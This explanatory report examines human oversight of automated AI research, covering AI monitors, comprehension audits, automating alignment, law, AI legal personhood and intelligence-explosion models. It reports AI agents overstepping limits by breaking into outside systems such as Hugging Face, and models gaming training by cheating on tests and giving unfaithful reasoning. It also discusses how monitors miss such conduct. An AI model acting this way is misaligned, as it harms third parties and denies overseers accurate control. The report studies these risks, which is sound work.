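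Much therefore depends on how good the AI monitors are. Anthropic replayed its usual training monitors over the training of Hacker-Opus, a model that had learned to cheat. MINT Research reports that the monitors flagged 97% of the environments in which the model cheated at least 1% of the time. But the test was easier because the model's written reasoning openly described the cheating.

AI did less well at investigating the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the outside investigators used AI to analyse the records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and was too confident. The investigators reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. AI let people search records they could never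 have read unaided, but people still had to find out what it missed.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, track the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

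Few specialists now propose that people go back to reviewing everything. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, who signed the paper on intelligence explosions, says that human capacity is no longer sufficient and that AI already has to monitor the agents, according to InfoCom. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test the companies' claims about their monitors. They would check, for example, whether the monitors cover every internal use of AI and whether there are grounds to trust them. People would then supervise the monitors rather than the agents. This could work if the evaluators can create realistic tests, since a few people can test a monitor that checks millions of transcripts.

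### Comprehension audits

People can have good monitors and still not understand the research. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Auditors would pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would have to explain it, however much of it AI had done.

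The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last ninety minutes. The contributors get little notice, so they cannot learn the material just for the audit. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made during the work, and know the findings and their analysis well. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them must have understood it when they approved the work.

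Even if an agent did the work, a team that wanted to put easy passages first in a training text would itself have to explain how the program ranks the passages, why the two test models are comparable and why any runs were left out.

The contributors can pass, pass on condition that they fill certain gaps, or fail. They fail if there is even one critical gap. The company must then withhold everything that depends on the contribution, even from internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

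Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea of a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, overseers still approve the work, but their approval is not evidence that the work is sound. Nobody has given this threshold a number. Bodkin and colleagues leave the judgment to trained auditors and admit that the written criteria for it are immature.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

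chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one substandard contribution takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions are below standard, and 90 if one in twenty are. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous piece of work.

A team could also pass the test by explaining every decision correctly and still have overlooked a flaw that no one thought to ask about. Exempting the inner workings of trained models is reasonable, since nobody could meet a stricter standard, but it leaves out one of the main dangers, that training could give the next model an aim nobody intended.

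The proposal also faces practical obstacles. No laboratory has tried the audits, few people outside the companies are qualified to conduct them, and a company in a race will not want to wait while its staff study code that already works. Bodkin and colleagues think binding rules for all the leading laboratories would best address this competitive pressure. The proposal would still improve on existing measures, because published figures on how much work AI does, or how often people step in, do not measure whether those people understand what they are approving.

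### Whether AI can take over alignment research

If people cannot keep up, AI might do the safety work as well. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Conitzer thinks it is sensible to use AI to help with this research, but writes that fully automating it "seems a contradiction in terms".

The argument is that people must first build and align the AI that will do the alignment research. If they then withdraw completely, this will be the last alignment work they ever do. Everything later depends on whether they got it right, and they will have no chance to correct it. Conitzer doubts that people can do this work well, because they do not have a clear idea of what might happen next. Leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that researchers clearly anticipated them.

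Conitzer saw this lack of clarity at a meeting organised by the non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, where his group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. He concluded that the members were imagining very different outcomes. In the most extreme outcome, AI would think about the world in ways that people could not follow, and asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

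The best reply draws on an argument Jan Leike made in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. He argued that people need not align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI about as capable as a good human researcher, align it well enough to do useful alignment research, and use its results to align a slightly stronger system. He also argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could keep checking the results. He later co-wrote Anthropic's weak-teacher study, in which agents did far better than two human researchers. Supporters can add that human researchers working alone would fall behind a fast loop, so refusing to automate safety work might leave too little of it done for the more capable systems.

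If people keep checking, alignment research is not fully automated, and Conitzer's objection does not apply. Leike's plan then depends on the same conditions as any other supervision. For people to withdraw altogether, each AI would have to align the next one well enough that mistakes did not build up.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the first AI fails to align its successor, *e*₂ the chance that the second one fails, and so on. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is:

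(1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₙ)

If the chance of failure stays at 1% per step, the series has only a 61% chance of success after 50 steps. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves at each step, because each AI is better at alignment than the last, the series has about a 98% chance of success however long it runs. Supporters of full automation need the chance of failure to fall in roughly this way. That is possible, but more capable systems may also be harder to align, which would raise the chance of failure.

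Evidence from today's systems gives people little reason to withdraw, since even the best model in the TASTE experiment judged safety proposals barely better than chance. Conitzer accepts that automated alignment research would be better than nothing if somebody started the loop anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He has the impression that even the strongest supporters of such research do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

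### What law and policy demand

European law has a detailed rule on human oversight, but it barely applies to AI research. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and stop the system. This covers most of what a supervisor needs, but the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Srikumar and Nguyen add that regulators are assuming there are mature tools for monitoring large numbers of agents, which do not yet exist.

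The Act does not list AI research among its high-risk uses. Article 2 also excludes AI systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and any research, testing or development on an AI system before the company puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers could argue that an agent in daily use in a laboratory is already in service, since the Act's definition includes a company's own use. Article 14 would still apply only if the system counted as high-risk.

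California's SB 53 comes closer to covering the research loop. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risks from using these models internally, as Help Net Security notes. But Chan and colleagues consider existing reporting rules inadequate because these rules either do not properly cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify what companies must measure.

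In September 2026, Chan and colleagues asked governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how people oversee it and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also suggested that independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power stations. The paper's signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both took part in a personal capacity. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, proposes monitoring high-stakes experiments and building in the option to shut them down.

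OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which will have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but a company can replace a supervisor that it chooses and pays.

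A legal requirement would deal with this problem, but one seems unlikely in the United States for now. President Trump has rejected new rules on AI, as Ghaffary reports, and told the United Nations that his country would refuse any globalist scheme to control the technology.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that people must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks.

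Such an agreement would have to define control. Based on Anthropic's August figures, one government could say that people control the company's agents because staff set the agents' tasks and can switch them off, while another could say that people lack control because staff read almost nothing of what the agents do.

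## Whether machines can be held responsible

Frey's second condition is that machines take over responsibility along with cognition. People use "responsibility" for at least five things: causing an outcome, being able to explain it, deserving blame for it, paying for the damage, and having the authority to approve the act. The same party is often responsible in all five senses, but not always. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee caused the injury, can explain it, deserves some blame and had the authority to operate, but an insurer will probably pay.

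### The parts of responsibility

Suppose an AI agent at a laboratory needs more text for an experiment, so it breaks into a publisher's server, copies the archive and damages the files.

The agent caused the damage in the way a faulty valve can cause a flood. This causal part of responsibility requires no mind, so machines can already bear it. The people who built the agent and gave it the task also helped cause the damage, so identifying the agent as a cause does not settle who should answer for it.

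The agent can also explain part of what happened. Its log records every command, which is more than most people could remember, but its stated reasons are less reliable. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. People also invent reasons for their behaviour, but a court can question a person again a year later, by which time the company may have retired the model.

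Blame is the hardest part of responsibility to apply to machines. Philosophers usually think people deserve blame only if they were able to understand that the act was wrong and to avoid it. Some AI agents may partly meet the first requirement. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agents that attacked outside systems to pass a test knew they should not cheat. People disagree about whether this was moral understanding or only an accurate prediction of human disapproval. Many people also think blame is pointless unless its target can feel guilt or suffer punishment. A laboratory can retrain a model to stop breaking into servers, but this is more like repairing a machine than punishing a wrongdoer.

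Paying compensation requires money and a legal way to collect it, but no feelings. A machine could do it if the law let it own property. The law does not currently allow this.

Machines already have some authority to approve or refuse. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too far, and AI monitors at Anthropic block some actions by the company's AI agents. People gave these systems their authority and can take it back. A laboratory could let an AI system approve the next training run, and nothing about the system itself would make the approval invalid.

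### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, people normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous machine can act in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

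Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers had warned the army that it might choose badly, so blaming them seems unfair. The officer who launched it did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. The aircraft chose the target, but Sparrow thought punishing it would make no sense because it cannot suffer. He believed a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

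The most common reply is that whoever deploys the machine remains responsible, because they can foresee the risk even if they cannot foresee the particular harm. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but knows that it might bite somebody. Similarly, AI laboratories now know that agents under pressure to pass a test may attack other companies' systems.

This reply is a better argument for making the deployer pay than for blaming it. A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution may owe the publisher money for the damaged files even though it did nothing wrong. Compensation may be enough for a damaged archive, but when soldiers are killed, as in Sparrow's case, many people would also want somebody to blame.

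In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. A system may cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. People who use a system may be unable to explain their actions to those affected, and officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public. Engineers and managers may also fail to see that preventing the harm was their job. Each gap needs its own remedy. A rule that makes a company compensate victims, for example, does not help an official explain why a computer refused somebody a benefit. They recommended designing the technology and the organisation around it so that the system responds to relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

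Another reply is that human beings are not the only ones who can be responsible. Christian List (2021) compared AI systems with groups, which can make decisions that most of their members would reject. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to release a model, and company policy is to release it if it is both safe and useful. Ana and Ben think it is safe, and Ben and Carla think it is useful. A majority accepts each point, so the company releases the model, although only Ben believes it meets both conditions. If the release does harm, it seems unfair to blame Ana or Carla, but the company can still be held responsible.

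According to List, a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. He thought an AI system might one day meet the same conditions. He suggested that, until then, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if somebody has agreed to accept liability.

One weakness of the comparison is that an AI system might satisfy List's conditions and still have nothing it minds losing. A company, by contrast, responds to fines and disgrace largely because the people in it would lose money, jobs or reputation.

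*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that responsibility could extend to AI agents when tracing it further is impractical. That would give companies a reason to make tracing impractical, for example by keeping poor records or passing a task through many agents.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall unfairly on a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system and the company behind it.

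One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off, and pilots who were used to having it fly the plane had to take over in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming the crash on pilot error ignores how automation had left them unprepared.

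In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the collision, but its software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

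A laboratory could easily put its human reviewers in the same position. Anthropic's reviewers see only a tiny fraction of its agents' transcripts. If an agent caused a disaster and the reviewers had never seen its transcript, it would be unfair to blame them, even if their job description clearly made them responsible for oversight.

### Inventors, authors and chatbots

Courts have considered whether a machine can hold a legal role normally held by a person. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected his application in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2023. An Australian judge sided with Thaler, but a higher court reversed the decision.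 South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions meet the requirements for a patent.

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming another of his systems as its author. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that American copyright law requires a human author. The judges noted that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's lifespan and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine.

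Academic publishing has a similar rule for a different reason. *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) argues that language models cannot be authors of papers because they cannot answer for the consequences.

None of these rules stops a machine from inventing. Thaler's applications failed because he named DABUS as the inventor, and the courts did not have to decide whether it had invented the devices. An invention with no human inventor may be impossible to patent. That matters to a drug company that needs years of protection to recover its costs, but much less to an AI laboratory, which can keep a new training method secret and use it to build its next model.

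Courts have also refused to let companies blame their machines. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia observed that this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called the argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows how readily ordinary law can hold a company responsible for what its machine says.

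Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This rules out a defense based on the autonomy central to Matthias's argument, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

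### Laws for and against AI personhood

A legal person can have rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. It doesn't have to be human, since companies are legal persons. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Parliament listed this as a long-term option. Its other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

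More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving AI systems legal personality, and the Commission did not take up the idea. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that two European advisory bodies also opposed it, in 2017 and 2019. In 2020, the Parliament itself stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that does the harm. Europe has instead extended manufacturers' liability through a revised directive that counts software as a product. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

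Several American states have banned AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which in June still listed Tennessee's bill as pending. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass such a law and reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills.

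These bills are partly meant to keep companies responsible. The Oklahoma representative Cody Maynard, whose bill passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2, told Public Radio Tulsa that without such a law, the maker of a self-driving car might blame a crash on the technology. A Missouri bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) would make the owner or user responsible for any harm. That rule is simple, but the developer is usually the one who can correct a fault in the model.

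*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that the bans are premature. It says that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and that a ban could discourage later legislators from working out who should pay when highly autonomous systems do damage.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, propose an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily business an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its single owner, a person or another company, would have to supply enough capital, and would be liable for the company's debts only if the company had too little capital or the owner used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The state would test the idea for 30 months under a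 committee that could suspend any of these companies.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would presume that an AI agent knows every fact it holds or could derive from its training. It would also presume that the agent intended everything it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A court could then assign liability that depends on knowledge or intent without deciding whether the agent had a real intention, but this would not make the agent deserve blame.

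Even this company would need people. The owner would have to sign most of its official filings under penalty of perjury, and its registered agent would need the contact details of a human representative.

Critics worry that the owner's protection matters more than the company's liability. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez has denied that this is the aim and said the state wants to define "where exactly liability lands" (quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*). Fasken expects the bill to wait until the legislature returns in January 2027 (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026).

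### Limited rights for AI

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a more ambitious reason for granting AI legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that a highly capable AI system with its own goals but no rights would have little to lose by attacking people, because they could already switch it off or take whatever it produces. People would know this and have a reason to strike first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither could trust the other's promise to keep it.

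Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and an AI that attacked people would lose all the future benefits. In a simplified version, an AI that cares only about its own goals keeps the peace if:

*V* > *p* × *G*

Here *V* is the value to the AI of continued trade, *p* is the chance that an attack would succeed, and *G* is what the AI would gain from success, assuming that failure leaves it with nothing. Rights raise *V*, but a more capable AI would probably have a higher *p*, and *V* might fall if people eventually had little to offer it. Rights might therefore work best on systems that are not yet strong enough to win. An AI with property could also pay damages, which would fill the gap in compensation.

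Pope Leo XIV argued against AI personhood in a speech to AI scientists at the Vatican on October 30, 2026. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports his warning that personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims facing "a faceless entity". He also said that machines do not know from within what responsibility means.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object to giving AI even the limited rights that companies have. They fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to others until people lost power to it. They recommend that a human control every AI system, and that its decisions be readable in court so that nobody can use it to avoid liability. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* names as a co-organiser of the Vatican meeting, so these warnings come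 partly from the same circle.

The Pope is mostly worried about AI systems that a company builds, profits from and can shut down. His objection is strong in that case, because making the system a legal person would add a second defendant with less money and give the company someone else to blame. Salib and Goldstein are mostly concerned with systems that people can no longer reliably control. Holding people responsible would be less useful there, since they could not stop the harm. But letting such a system own property could help it gain the resources to win a conflict.

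### Insurance

Victims can receive compensation without anyone deserving blame. New Zealand's public scheme pays people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and in exchange they mostly give up the right to sue. An AI laboratory could similarly buy insurance against damage by its agents. The insurer would want to know how the laboratory controls the agents, and could charge more if the controls were poor.

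Insurance works by pooling risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $1 million in damage. An insurer covering them all should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will hardly ever receive more than 140. But if every company uses the same model and the risk comes from a single hidden defect, there may be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other, costing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about seventy times as much money available to survive a bad year.

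Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this point about companies run by AI, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He adds that such companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among a thousand of them, each with very little capital. A victim could then collect damages only from the company that caused the harm. Zucca concludes that the incentives of the model's developer matter most, but that the developer bears only a small part of the cost of a defect under current rules.

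A catastrophe could cause more damage than any insurer or laboratory can pay for, and the worst ones would leave nobody alive to claim compensation. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been far worse. A company would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts being able to estimate how bad they might have been.

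### Proof that a machine can check

Sometimes people need a responsible author only because they cannot check the work themselves. A proof that a computer can check removes that need. Nobody had to trust Levent Alpöge or Claude when he released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis they had found together, because it was written in Lean.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. They confirmed that the statement it proved exactly matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This check ruled out the possibility that the 17 million lines correctly proved an easier statement. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not assumed what it was supposed to prove.

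The checkers could have had faults, so the communities used several, written in different programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The communities also checked an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

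Here the certificate provides much of the assurance that an author's reputation used to provide, but it does not explain the proof. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that Alpöge still wants to understand the proof better and simplify it, so that other researchers can use its ideas. The certificate does not replace every approval either. On November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

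The method also works only if someone can state exactly what the machine should prove. A laboratory can ask for a proof that a program never reads memory it should not. But nobody knows how to write "the next model has the aims we intended" as a statement in Lean, and no proof can establish that training the model is a good idea. Formal proof can therefore reduce the need for trust in parts of the research loop, but not in the decisions that worry people most.

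### Whether the research loop needs a responsible machine

Frey's condition is ambiguous when applied to an automated research loop. It may mean that machines themselves must bear responsibility before people can leave the loop, or only that somebody must. A company can bear responsibility without any of its staff taking part in the research.

Many mistakes in the loop would hurt only the laboratory. If an agent puts easy passages first in the training text and this spoils a full-sized run, the laboratory loses money but has no victim to compensate. It can correct or replace the agent without deciding whether the agent deserves blame.

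When an AI agent harms outsiders, the law can hold the company responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists questions that courts need to answer about each act of an agent, including whom it acted for, what authority it had, and who is liable. These questions may be hard to answer when agents from different companies deal with one another very quickly. Inside a single laboratory, all the agents normally act for the same company, even when a task passes through many of them.

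A Delaware corporation still needs people even if AI does all its research, because state law requires every director to be a human being. The state's courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. But directors could approve a yearly budget, read a few reports and leave every research decision to AI. They would then be legally responsible for the research loop while barely supervising it and without improving its work.

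Responsibility is therefore a weaker obstacle to automating the loop than Frey's condition suggests. A laboratory does not need a machine that deserves blame or can pay damages, because the company is already legally responsible. But this does not make the loop safe, because the threat of a lawsuit encourages care only up to what the company could lose, and a disaster might do far more harm to the rest of the world.

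Frey's argument is stronger for inventions in the wider world, where the law often requires approval from a particular kind of person. In the European Union, a qualified person must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale, even if an AI designed the drug. A licensed engineer signs to release an airliner after maintenance, and a court's ruling needs a judge. Since April 2026, Delaware law has specified that no nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, may hold a licence as a physician or nurse, according to Morrison Foerster. People are necessary in these cases because the law requires them, and legislators could change that.

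### What a signature is worth

A person's signature is a weak check if that person does not understand the work. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that as AI systems act more independently, holding their developers or owners responsible increasingly becomes a formality, because those people no longer make the real decisions. It proposes legal personhood for AI as a practical response.

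In 2023, a New York lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed a court filing that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. It cited cases that did not exist, and LoDuca had not read them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca's signature gave the court someone to punish, which probably made other lawyers more careful. But it did not stop the false cases from reaching the court, which is what requiring a lawyer to take responsibility for the filing was meant to do.

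Making the AI a legal person would not have helped, because somebody would still have had to check the cases. The better remedy is to make sure the person who signs can judge the work. The National Law Review article recommends copying financial regulation, which requires firms such as stockbrokers to name the people responsible for supervising their automated systems. If a trading program malfunctions, the firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the software.

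In August 2012, a faulty software update made the automated system of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, send millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Knight's legal responsibility was clear throughout, but that did not enable anyone to stop the program in time.

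The article recommends that a company name a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous AI system. This person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. The company would also keep written procedures for monitoring the system and referring cases to people. Supervision would range from light for a program that drafts emails to heavy for one that can change its own code. A person would have to give documented approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

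In a research laboratory, that last rule would restore a human decision at the point where one model creates the next. It would also discourage senior managers from staying ignorant, since they would answer for the result. But a manager who has one day to approve a thousand-page AI-written case for the next training run, with a rival close behind, could easily become a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, the company would have to give its named supervisor enough time and staff to examine the case, and accept the delay if the supervisor said no.

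## How far a remaining human step slows an intelligence explosion

How much time a laboratory loses waiting for a supervisor's decision depends on how the human work fits into the rest of the research loop. A person who spends two weeks approving each new model slows the loop much less than a person who has to take part in every experiment.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

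*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

Suppose AI takes over 95% of the work of AI research and does it 100 times faster than people did. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 5 days of human work and just under a day of AI work, so research runs 16.8 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the 5 days of human work would remain, so research could never run more than 20 times faster.

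| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A laboratory in the third row gains little by making its AI faster. Increasing the AI's speed-up from 100 times to 1,000 times raises the overall speed-up only from 16.8 to 19.6, while keeping the AI at 100 times and halving the human share to 2.5% raises it to 28.8. The closer a laboratory gets to full automation, the more it can gain by removing the remaining people.

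A limit of a 20-fold speedup is also not very reassuring, because a laboratory working at that speed would do ten years of research in six months. Even if Frey is right that people remain the bottleneck, AI could still improve far faster than governments are used to.

### Using more AI in place of people

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice, a laboratory might make do with less. It could run a hundred small experiments, for example, where it would once have asked an experienced researcher which three to run. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a formula:

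*Y* = (*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is AI labour, *H* is human labour and *α* is the weight given to AI labour. The higher *ρ* is, the more easily AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour. If *ρ* is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law.

If *ρ* is negative, the AI term shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, and output cannot exceed (1 − *α*)^(1/*ρ*) × *H*. If *ρ* is positive, output can grow without limit as *K* grows. The table uses *α* = 0.95.

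| *ρ* | Output with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17*H* | 20*H* |
| −0.5 | 48*H* | 400*H* |
| 0.5 | 91*H* | No limit |

Changing *ρ* from −1 to −0.5 makes the limit 20 times higher, at 400, but a laboratory would need about 2,100 times as much AI labour as human labour to reach even half of it.

The limit is higher still if researchers leave the tasks AI has taken over and concentrate on the rest, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes. If only 5% of the tasks still need people, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much human attention. The limit then rises from 20 to 400 if *ρ* is −1, and from 400 to 8,000 if it is −0.5. Even with this shift, the limit is only 20 if research needs its tasks in strict proportion, so that doing more of one never makes up for too little of another.

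Nobody has measured *ρ* for people and AI in AI research. Tadepalli reports that growth models usually use values equivalent to a *ρ* between −1 and −0.5, based on how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. The nearest direct evidence is Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power at leading laboratories. The two replace each other easily in their main model, but hardly do in a second model that allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. The findings also concern a different pair of inputs, so the human limit could be as low as 20 or might not exist.

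### A human step in every generation

People might instead be needed only once per generation of models, to approve the next one. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months. This never exceeds 24 months, so in theory infinitely many generations fit into two years.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that obstacles in real systems usually flatten such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that date. Nobody knows when growth in AI research would flatten.

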